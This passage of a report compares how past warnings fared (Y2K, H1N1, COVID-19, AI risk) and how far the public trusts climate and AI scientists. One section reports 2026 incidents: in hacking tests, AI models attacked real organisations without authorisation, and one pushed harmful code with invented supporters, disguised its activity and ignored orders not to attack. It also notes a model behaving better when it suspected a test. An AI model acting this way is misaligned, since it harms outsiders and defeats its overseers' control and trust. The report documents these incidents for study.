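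Organisations could have hidden a payroll error out of embarrassment, but people would have noticed a national power cut. The comparison is therefore strong evidence against the predictions of collapse, and fairly strong evidence that most small organisations could have waited and fixed whatever broke. It is much weaker evidence that critical systems could have waited, because Italy repaired those too.

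Quiggin also argues that people could have learned this earlier. Gartner had estimated that 35% of failures would happen during 1999, as systems began handling dates in 2000. No critical system failed in 1999, so in his view everyone should have expected less trouble in January. Quiggin has an interest here because he publicly doubted the danger in 1999, but that also means he made his forecast before the event.

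After the quiet New Year, Rankin reported in *Rankin On Thursday* that some people called the scare a conspiracy by computer consultants. The Irish Times' *An epic global disaster that failed to materialise* asked whether it had been "the biggest global con of all time". Quiggin thinks consultants mostly took advantage of an existing fear. He thinks a bigger problem was that managers who recommended waiting would get little credit for being right and a lot of blame for being wrong, while managers who ordered repairs could always say the repairs had worked. Umpleby, who collected accounts of the repair work, reports that one British project manager expected only small effects but kept quiet because he needed his bosses' support.

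Such a clear result changed fewer minds than one might expect. "Everyone claimed victory", Quiggin later wrote in *Y2K*. The Senate committee, which had promoted the repairs, judged that the spending had been necessary. Australia spent an estimated A$12 billion, and its government's 17-page final report contained no comparison of costs and benefits. Quiggin believes most people eventually accepted the sceptics' view.

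### One pandemic too mild, one too severe

WHO was right in 2009 that H1N1 was a pandemic, but governments had prepared for a much deadlier one. Some of WHO's advisers had ties to drug companies, though the early hospital figures could have alarmed people without such ties.

In the Mexican study of 899 hospital patients, about 24 of the critically ill died, or 2.7% of all the patients. If only one infected person in 100 had gone to hospital, a hypothetical figure, those deaths would have come from about 90,000 infections, and the death rate would have been below 0.03%. Early estimates of death rates are often too high for this reason, because doctors see the sickest people first.

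Eleven years later, governments made the opposite mistake and were unprepared for COVID-19, despite decades of warnings that such a pandemic was inevitable, as Goldschmidt (2022) notes in *The Global Health Security Index*. The warnings were correct, but they gave no date, so years without a pandemic couldn't prove them wrong, and anyone who kept repeating them would eventually be right.

COVID-19 is also weak evidence about what probability forecasters should have given to a pandemic. Suppose one expert put the chance of a severe pandemic at 2.5% a year and another put it at 5%. Over 20 years, the chance of at least one would be 40% on the first estimate and 64% on the second. A pandemic in that time favours the second estimate, but only by 1.6 to 1.

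The Global Health Security Index was easier to test. Published in October 2019, it scored 195 countries from 0 to 100 on how well they could prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. The United States came first with 83.5 and Britain second with 77.9. If the scores were useful, countries with higher scores should have had fewer deaths, giving a negative correlation between the two.

*The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* reported a weak correlation of 0.31 between the scores and deaths in the first months of the pandemic. Goldschmidt followed 20 European countries over a longer period.

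| Date | Correlation between score and COVID-19 death rate |
|---|---|
| July 2020 | +0.52 |
| End of 2020 | None |
| July 2021 | −0.55 |
| End of 2021 | −0.71 |

The index thus looked misleading in 2020 and quite accurate a year later. Part of the reason is that better prepared countries count their deaths more completely. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* compared countries 300 days after their first reported case. After correcting for unreported deaths, age and income, it found that countries with a 10% higher score had a death rate about 10% lower, though the margin of error included no difference.

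The bigger objection is that wealth predicted deaths as well as the index did. In Goldschmidt's 20 countries, excess mortality (deaths above the normal level) had a correlation of −0.69 with the index and −0.71 with income per person. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, studied 59 countries and found that the link between the index and excess mortality weakened when they compared richer countries only with each other and poorer countries only with each other. They used the 2021 edition of the index, which came out too late to be a forecast of the pandemic. Goldschmidt points out that nobody knows in advance whether a government will use the capacity it has, a limit that better scoring can't easily remove.

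Researchers had warned of a pandemic for decades, but this did little for their standing with the heads of NIH, who turned away from preparedness without giving the researchers any credit for anticipating a pandemic.

### AI models that went beyond their instructions

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Dario Amodei and several colleagues published in 2016, listed ways an AI system might do harm while pursuing its assigned task, such as causing damaging side effects or cheating to meet the goal. It gave no dates or probabilities, so later events could confirm its warnings but hardly refute them.

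Later warnings were more specific. In April 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that two Anthropic models had not spontaneously sabotaged safety research in its tests, but might behave differently in the real world. On 21 July AISI reported cheating in all of its tests of hacking ability. A week later its security team noticed unusual data leaving one of those tests.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of an exercise in which AI models were supposed to hack a simulated network. In 10 runs, models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and an OpenAI model took two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a public software project and invented people to argue for it. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

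In September Anthropic published an assessment of four other incidents, in which its models broke into outside organisations' systems during tests. According to the instructions, the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected.

These incidents fit the warning that a model may pursue its task in ways nobody authorised. They give less support to the fear that models have secret aims, because Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned exercises and no attempt at concealment. In AISI's worst case, however, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless when someone challenged the code in public.

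It is also unclear to what extent the models believed their targets were part of the exercise. In July, Anthropic said the models had believed this and called the incidents closer to operational failures. It withdrew that explanation in September after concluding that the models' reasoning was biased towards whatever let them continue.

In AISI's October report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested the question by replaying the incident in a simulation. They added as many as 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the target was a real person with no part in the test. Mythos 5 attacked in every run they observed, although when asked separately it mostly said that attacking would harm a real person. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

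AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. Simon Willison, a software developer, found the result "entirely unsurprising" under those conditions. But people whom critics accuse of exaggerating AI's dangers had underestimated this one. AISI wrote that it had not anticipated such severity, and Anthropic had found no sign of it in its checks before release.

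Other AI forecasts were premature. In February 2019 OpenAI, where Amodei then worked, held back the full version of its text generator GPT-2 for fear of misuse. It released the model that November, after seeing no strong evidence of misuse. Anyone could then download it, and no obvious disaster followed, which is fair evidence that OpenAI had worried too much about that model. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would do better within five years, but hospitals still needed radiologists in 2021.

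Both critics and supporters of AI warnings can choose examples that suit them, such as GPT-2 for critics and the 2026 incidents for supporters. Hausfather and colleagues avoided this problem by searching for every early climate projection that met fixed criteria. Without a similar list for AI, nobody can say how often its forecasters are right.

### Who disclosed the AI incidents

OpenAI disclosed an incident of its own on 21 July, Anthropic on 30 July and AISI on 4 August. For a similar case at Meta, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) cites a press report instead of a company disclosure.

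Anthropic had something to gain from publishing the incidents, which it used to argue for slowing AI development. An account of a model breaking into real systems also advertises what the model can do. An article linked from Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances* was headlined "Real worry or marketing?" Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* said that OpenAI's report seemed intended about as much to promote its models' abilities as to inform the public.

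But Anthropic also told customers and future shareholders that its models had attacked strangers and that its checks had missed the problem. Its September assessment is more believable than its July one because Anthropic withdrew an excuse. Anthropic published the transcript of the worst incident and gave METR wide access to investigate all four incidents.

AISI sells nothing, but a frightening discovery helps a safety institute justify its budget. It also had to admit that it had left internet access open without adequate monitoring. AISI and Anthropic discussed their findings during the investigation, so their analyses are not fully independent, but AISI is also giving METR access for a separate review.

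The incidents changed how AISI and Anthropic run their tests, but evidently didn't persuade everyone else. Serazio was still describing AI researchers' warnings as part of a sales pitch after Coxon resigned in September.

Future evidence may be harder to interpret. Anthropic says its new monitors reliably catch this kind of behaviour, and Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that one newer model behaved better partly because it recognised it might be in a test. If no model attacks a stranger in 2027, people could argue over whether the safeguards worked or the danger was always small, much as they did about Y2K.

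## Whether the public and policymakers came to trust the warners

Disclosures, inquiries and accurate forecasts can give people good reasons to believe a warning, but most people never hear about them. Surveys show roughly how much people trust some of the groups that give warnings, though they are much less useful for finding out why.

### How Americans rate climate and AI scientists

Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025), in *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, asked a panel chosen to represent American adults the same 13 questions about three groups. They asked about climate scientists in November 2023, and about AI scientists and scientists in general in February 2024 and February 2025. Between 1,500 and 1,750 people took part each time.

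The questions cover five factors: whether scientists are credible, prudent, unbiased and willing to correct mistakes, and whether their work is beneficial. Scores run from 1 to 5, and higher is more favourable, even for questions about faults.

| Question | Climate scientists, 2023 | AI scientists, 2025 | Scientists in general, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 3.83 | 3.65 | 3.91 |
| Trustworthy | 3.62 | 2.97 | 3.56 |
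| Share my values | 3.31 | 2.67 | 3.19 |
| Unintended consequences | 2.99 | 2.33 | 2.85 |
| Cutting corners to get grants and publish | 3.12 | 2.80 | 2.91 |
| Unbiased conclusions | 3.31 | 2.79 | 3.24 |
| Benefit people like me | 3.29 | 3.34 | 3.88 |

AI scientists scored worse overall than the other two groups in both years. Climate scientists and scientists in general did not differ significantly.

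Walter and colleagues attribute the low scores for AI mainly to the worry that AI research has unintended consequences and replaces old problems with new ones. AI scientists got their lowest score on that question. But scientists in general don't score very well on it either, and in 2025 the gap between AI scientists and scientists in general was slightly larger for trustworthiness (0.59) than for unintended consequences (0.52). People seem to distrust AI scientists themselves as well as worry about what they might build.

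The survey's questions were about "scientists working on artificial intelligence", who are not the same group as AI safety researchers. Most respondents were probably thinking of the people who build ChatGPT. The low scores are hard to interpret, because someone who expects AI research to cause new problems agrees with the people warning about it. AI safety researchers might even gain credibility from the same worry that makes AI scientists less credible.

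Politics predicted views of climate scientists far better than views of AI scientists. Whether people were liberal or conservative accounted for 31% of the variation in overall scores for climate scientists, compared with 17% for scientists in general in 2025 and 2% for AI scientists. Liberals rated climate scientists 1.32 points higher than conservatives did, a third of the whole scale. For AI scientists in 2025, the difference was 0.28 points.

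### Bias and grants

Three of the 13 questions are closely related to the charge of self-interest. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *ASK Trust in Science Surveys 2023* (2024) gives the percentages from the first two rounds, in which about 770 people each rated climate scientists and AI scientists.

| Share who agreed that these scientists... | Climate scientists | AI scientists | Scientists in general |
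|---|---|---|---|
| Do whatever it takes to get grants and publish, even cutting corners | 33% | 43% | 40% |
| Give the public unbiased conclusions | 47% | 23% | 45% |
| Can overcome human and political biases | 35% | 21% | 42% |

For decades, critics have accused climate scientists of chasing grants, yet people suspected them of it somewhat less than they suspected scientists in general. The difference isn't large compared with the margin of error, which is about 5 percentage points for the figures on climate and AI scientists. The question also combined grants with publishing, so people who agreed may have been thinking of ambitious academics rather than funders who buy conclusions.

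Climate scientists did worse than scientists in general only on overcoming human and political biases. If people worry more about climate scientists' politics than about their grants, disclosing the grants won't reassure them much.

Many people had no view of AI scientists. Asked whether AI scientists' conclusions were unbiased, for example, 23% agreed, 38% disagreed and 39% neither agreed nor disagreed.

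Walter and colleagues also tested which of the five factors predicted support for federal research funding. After controlling for the other factors and people's politics, they found that people who saw scientists as unbiased were no more likely to support funding for climate, AI or science in general. Seeing the work as beneficial predicted support in every case. Perceived bias may still matter, because people who think scientists are biased probably also rate them as less trustworthy, which counts under credibility. The question about grants probably counts towards prudence, which did predict support.

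### Medical scientists and business leaders

In an Annenberg survey in February 2024, 1,555 people said how much they trusted various groups to act in the best interest of people like them. Walter and colleagues didn't ask about pandemic researchers or security companies in the Annenberg surveys, so the closest groups are medical scientists and business leaders.

| Group | Trust a lot or a great deal | Trust not at all |
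|---|---|---|
| Medical scientists | 41% | 6% |
| Climate scientists | 39% | 16% |
| Scientists in general | 36% | 6% |
| AI scientists | 12% | 24% |
| Business leaders | 5% | 30% |

Medical scientists and business leaders are not a close match for pandemic and cybersecurity researchers. Most medical scientists don't study pandemics, and "business leaders" probably brings to mind rich executives rather than the analysts who write threat reports. A company's IT staff may well believe CrowdStrike about a particular attack while distrusting business leaders in general.

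The table also shows that slightly more people strongly trusted climate scientists than strongly trusted scientists in general, but almost three times as many didn't trust climate scientists at all. An average would hide both differences.

### What people make of AI companies' warnings

*The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports on a September 2026 Politico poll of more than 2,000 American adults. In the poll, 26% thought AI leaders' warnings about AI's dangers were a marketing stunt, and about two-thirds saw at least a moderate chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity.

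Landymore's conclusion that the public is mostly "buying what AI leaders are saying" goes a little too far. Some of the other 74% presumably had no opinion on whether the leaders were sincere. People can also accept a warning without trusting whoever gives it, or believe in the danger for other reasons, such as the news that summer of AI models breaking into real companies' systems.

Other polls suggest that most people take the danger of AI seriously and want somebody other than the companies to check its safety. Only 27% of Americans trusted businesses to use AI responsibly, according to Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*, and Gallup (2026) found that the share who think AI does more harm than good had risen from 31% to 39% in a year. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% were concerned about a threat to human survival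 and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. In a 2025 Gallup survey cited by the campaign group Public Citizen, 72% wanted independent experts to test AI products.

These results also bear on the claim that the warnings are advertising. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026) argued that frightening talk helps AI companies raise money but puts off consumers, and noted that only 26% of voters viewed AI positively. If the companies meant the warnings to win over the public, they have done badly, though the voter figure doesn't show how investors responded.

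AI may be becoming more political. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Perceived More Negatively than Climate Science or Science in General*, Walter said that AI had not been politicised in the United States, "at least not yet". By September 2026, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). The gap was much smaller in the Politico poll, where 70% of Kamala Harris's voters and 60% of Donald Trump's saw at least a moderate chance of AI destroying humanity. But both polls were about AI's dangers, and people who disagree about those might still trust AI scientists equally.

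### Trust and politics around the world

*Gaps in public trust between scientists and climate scientists* (Ghasemi, Cologna and colleagues, 2025) draws on answers from 69,534 people in 68 countries. On a scale from 1 to 5, trust in scientists averaged 3.62 and trust in climate scientists 3.50. Climate scientists scored lower in 43 countries and higher in six, with no clear difference in the other 19. Cosmos' *How political discourse impacts on trust in science* (2025) lists the six as China, Taiwan, South Korea, Egypt, Israel and Germany.

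Such a small average gap could easily come from how the survey measured trust. The score for scientists in general averages 12 questions about matters such as honesty and expertise, while the score for climate scientists comes from a single question about trust. Scientists in general scored above that single score for honesty but below it for openness to feedback, so a different mix of questions might have closed or reversed the gap. Walter and colleagues asked the same questions about both groups and found no significant difference in the United States, although several other studies have found that people trust climate scientists less.

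The political divide is easier to establish, and it varies between countries. Ghasemi and colleagues found that people on the right tended to trust climate scientists less in 28 countries and more in 16 others. In both groups of countries, the same pattern was weaker for trust in scientists generally.

A separate study of 10,641 people in 26 countries found that people on the right trusted climate scientists less than those on the left in 22 countries. The reverse was true in China and Indonesia, and politics made no difference in Egypt and Georgia. The divide was widest in rich democracies with high emissions, according to Columbia University Mailman School of Public Health's *Global Study Finds Trust of Climate Scientists Split Across Political Spectrum*. Participants were mostly young, and educated women were over-represented, so the figures may not hold for whole populations.

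This pattern suggests that politics affects whether people find the self-interest charge convincing. Funding alone can't easily explain the distrust of climate scientists, because left-wing and right-wing people in the same country are judging the same scientists, funded by the same grants. Ghasemi and colleagues point out that political leaders and oil companies in some countries have also worked hard to spread doubt.

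Low trust isn't the norm, either. In a survey of 8,400 people in seven countries, including India, Nigeria and Vietnam, scientists were the most trusted source of information on climate change (Tandon (2025), *Scientists are 'most trusted' source of climate information in global-south survey*).

### Before and after

Comparing trust before and after somebody adopts a practice can be a very misleading way to test it, because survey results can shift within months for other reasons. In the Annenberg surveys, the share of people who said scientists were trustworthy fell from 63% in November 2023 to 55% in February 2024.

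Trust in scientists fell 8 percentage points between two surveys less than three months apart, the second in February 2024. A different half of the panel answered each time, and the people who answered in February had rated climate scientists in the previous round, which may have affected how they thought about scientists in general. Other news could also have contributed. If a national academy had published all its members' financial interests in December 2023, the disclosure would therefore have appeared to reduce trust even if it had no effect.

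A steady score can also hide changes in trust. AI scientists' average score for trustworthiness barely moved, from 2.99 in February 2024 to 2.97 in February 2025. During that year Daniel Kokotajlo gave up his OpenAI shares to keep his freedom to criticise the company, and Epoch AI admitted that OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath. Perhaps neither event affected the public, or perhaps good and bad news cancelled out.

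Comparing trust in one institution with trust in others helps show whether a particular event caused a decline. If trust in WHO had fallen by 10 points after it published its advisers' interests, but trust in similar bodies that published nothing had fallen just as much, publication would probably have made little difference. The Swiss swine flu survey and the American polls on the leaked climate emails both allowed a rough comparison, and in both cases trust in other institutions or sources was also falling.

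### An experiment with 20 messages

Random assignment solves this problem, because the groups differ only by chance and live through the same news. The megastudy on trust in climate scientists will use it to compare 20 messages. According to the study's *Preregistration* (2026), dated 15 April, the researchers plan to recruit 22,000 Americans from an online panel. A thousand people will read or discuss each message, and a control group of 2,000 will read about neckties, baseball or dancing.

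All participants then rate climate scientists' competence, integrity, benevolence and openness. To rate integrity, for example, they say how honest, ethical and sincere most climate scientists are (Strengthening Trust in Climate Scientists Megastudy's *Research Design*). They also divide real money between themselves and the American Meteorological Society, which tests their conviction better than a slider rating does.

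Several messages correspond to practices that scientists have used to answer the self-interest charge.

| Message | What it tells people |
|---|---|
| Funding | Climate scientists earn ordinary salaries, and their field gets less money than medical research |
| Peer review | Independent experts check climate research |
| Model accuracy | Old climate models predicted warming well, despite some flaws |
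| Former sceptics | A television meteorologist and a former Republican congressman explain why they changed their minds |
| Corporate reliance | Insurers and other large companies use climate projections to make decisions |
| Oil industry misinformation | Oil companies paid for campaigns against climate scientists |

The *Questionnaire* contains the full text of the funding message. It first asks people how far they agree that climate scientists "are paid to support certain climate policies". It then gives a median salary of $80,060 and federal spending of $10.6 billion on climate and clean energy research, compared with $52.5 billion on biomedical research.

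That salary is for environmental scientists, a broader occupation. Like the usual reply to Henry Payne, the message also leaves unanswered his complaint about which research gets funded. Some people may first encounter the accusation in the question itself. If trust rises anyway, nobody will be able to tell which of the message's many facts raised it.

The insurance message is closer to a costly act, because insurers lose money if they rely on bad forecasts. But an insurer that overestimates the danger can also charge higher premiums, at least until a rival undercuts it.

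The researchers chose a sample size large enough to reliably detect an effect of about 2.2 points on the 100-point scale. Successful messages in an earlier climate megastudy moved people's attitudes by 1 to 4 points. The gap between liberals and conservatives in the survey by Walter and colleagues was about a third of the scale, roughly 15 times as large as 2.2 points. The two scales aren't identical, but a single short message won't close that gap.

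Because the researchers are testing 20 messages at once, there could be up to a 64% chance that at least one would pass the usual 5% significance test even if none worked. They will therefore apply a stricter test.

About a week later, they will question the control group again, along with the people who saw the five most effective messages. The effect will probably look smaller then, even if people don't change their minds back, because those five messages will have ranked highest partly by chance.

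No results had appeared by early December 2026, but another large experiment gives reason for modest expectations. *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (2026) found that several messages were persuasive, but none made people donate more to environmental causes.

Even a clear result would leave much of the question unanswered. None of the 20 messages, as the plan summarises them, describes a scientist who gave up money or a rule that keeps funders away from results. The participants are also members of the public, and a minister setting a budget might respond differently.

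### What policymakers did

Policymakers' actions are usually better evidence of what they believe than their speeches. If a finding enters a law, budget or standard after researchers have let outsiders check it, that is some sign that policymakers trusted it. But politicians also respond to their parties, crises and lobbyists, and they may act on a warning because voters believe it, even if they privately doubt it.

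In 2012, Ross Anderson's team of computer security researchers recommended spending less on antivirus software and more on catching criminals. Most of its members were still giving much the same advice in 2019, which suggests that governments had not followed it very far. Officials may have believed the research but not acted on it, because police find it hard to arrest hackers in other countries and security companies have an incentive to lobby for more prevention.

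The United States defended the WHO in 2010, when the interests of the WHO's flu advisers were still secret, but decided to leave in 2025, after the WHO had become more open. By then the president was from the other party and the country had been through a far deadlier pandemic. Trump's order to withdraw didn't mention drug companies, so it is poor evidence that openness failed, though it evidently wasn't enough to keep the United States in.

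In the United States, trust in climate science follows party quite closely. In 2025 the Trump administration cancelled the National Climate Assessment, a government report on how climate change affects the country, according to an NPR story cited in the megastudy's *Questionnaire*. The scientists who worked on it were volunteers. This came after the inquiries into the leaked emails, the IPCC's new rules on conflicts of interest, Berkeley Earth's reanalysis and the check on old climate models. Cost and the administration's support for fossil fuels may explain the cancellation better than any doubt about the scientists' honesty.

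Air pollution offers a cleaner comparison. EPA tightened its limit on fine particles in 2024, then turned against that limit in 2025 after the presidency changed hands, although the Health Effects Institute's reanalysis was just as good as it had been a year earlier.

With AI, policymakers have mostly asked for outside checks. Illinois passed its audit law in July 2026, and the White House Accord followed in September. METR's team started work inside Anthropic only in October, so that arrangement can't have persuaded anyone to pass the law. Both measures suggest that officials took the danger seriously enough to want more than the companies' own account of it. Senator Chris Van Hollen wanted to go further and called for mandatory safeguards and testing, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026).

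With midterm elections in November, voters gave politicians good reason to promise some oversight of AI, whether or not they believed the companies' warnings. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported in October that about eight in ten Americans thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and that 67% disapproved of how Trump was handling AI. Trump had resisted calls from the companies' own leaders to slow down, saying that China would gain an advantage.
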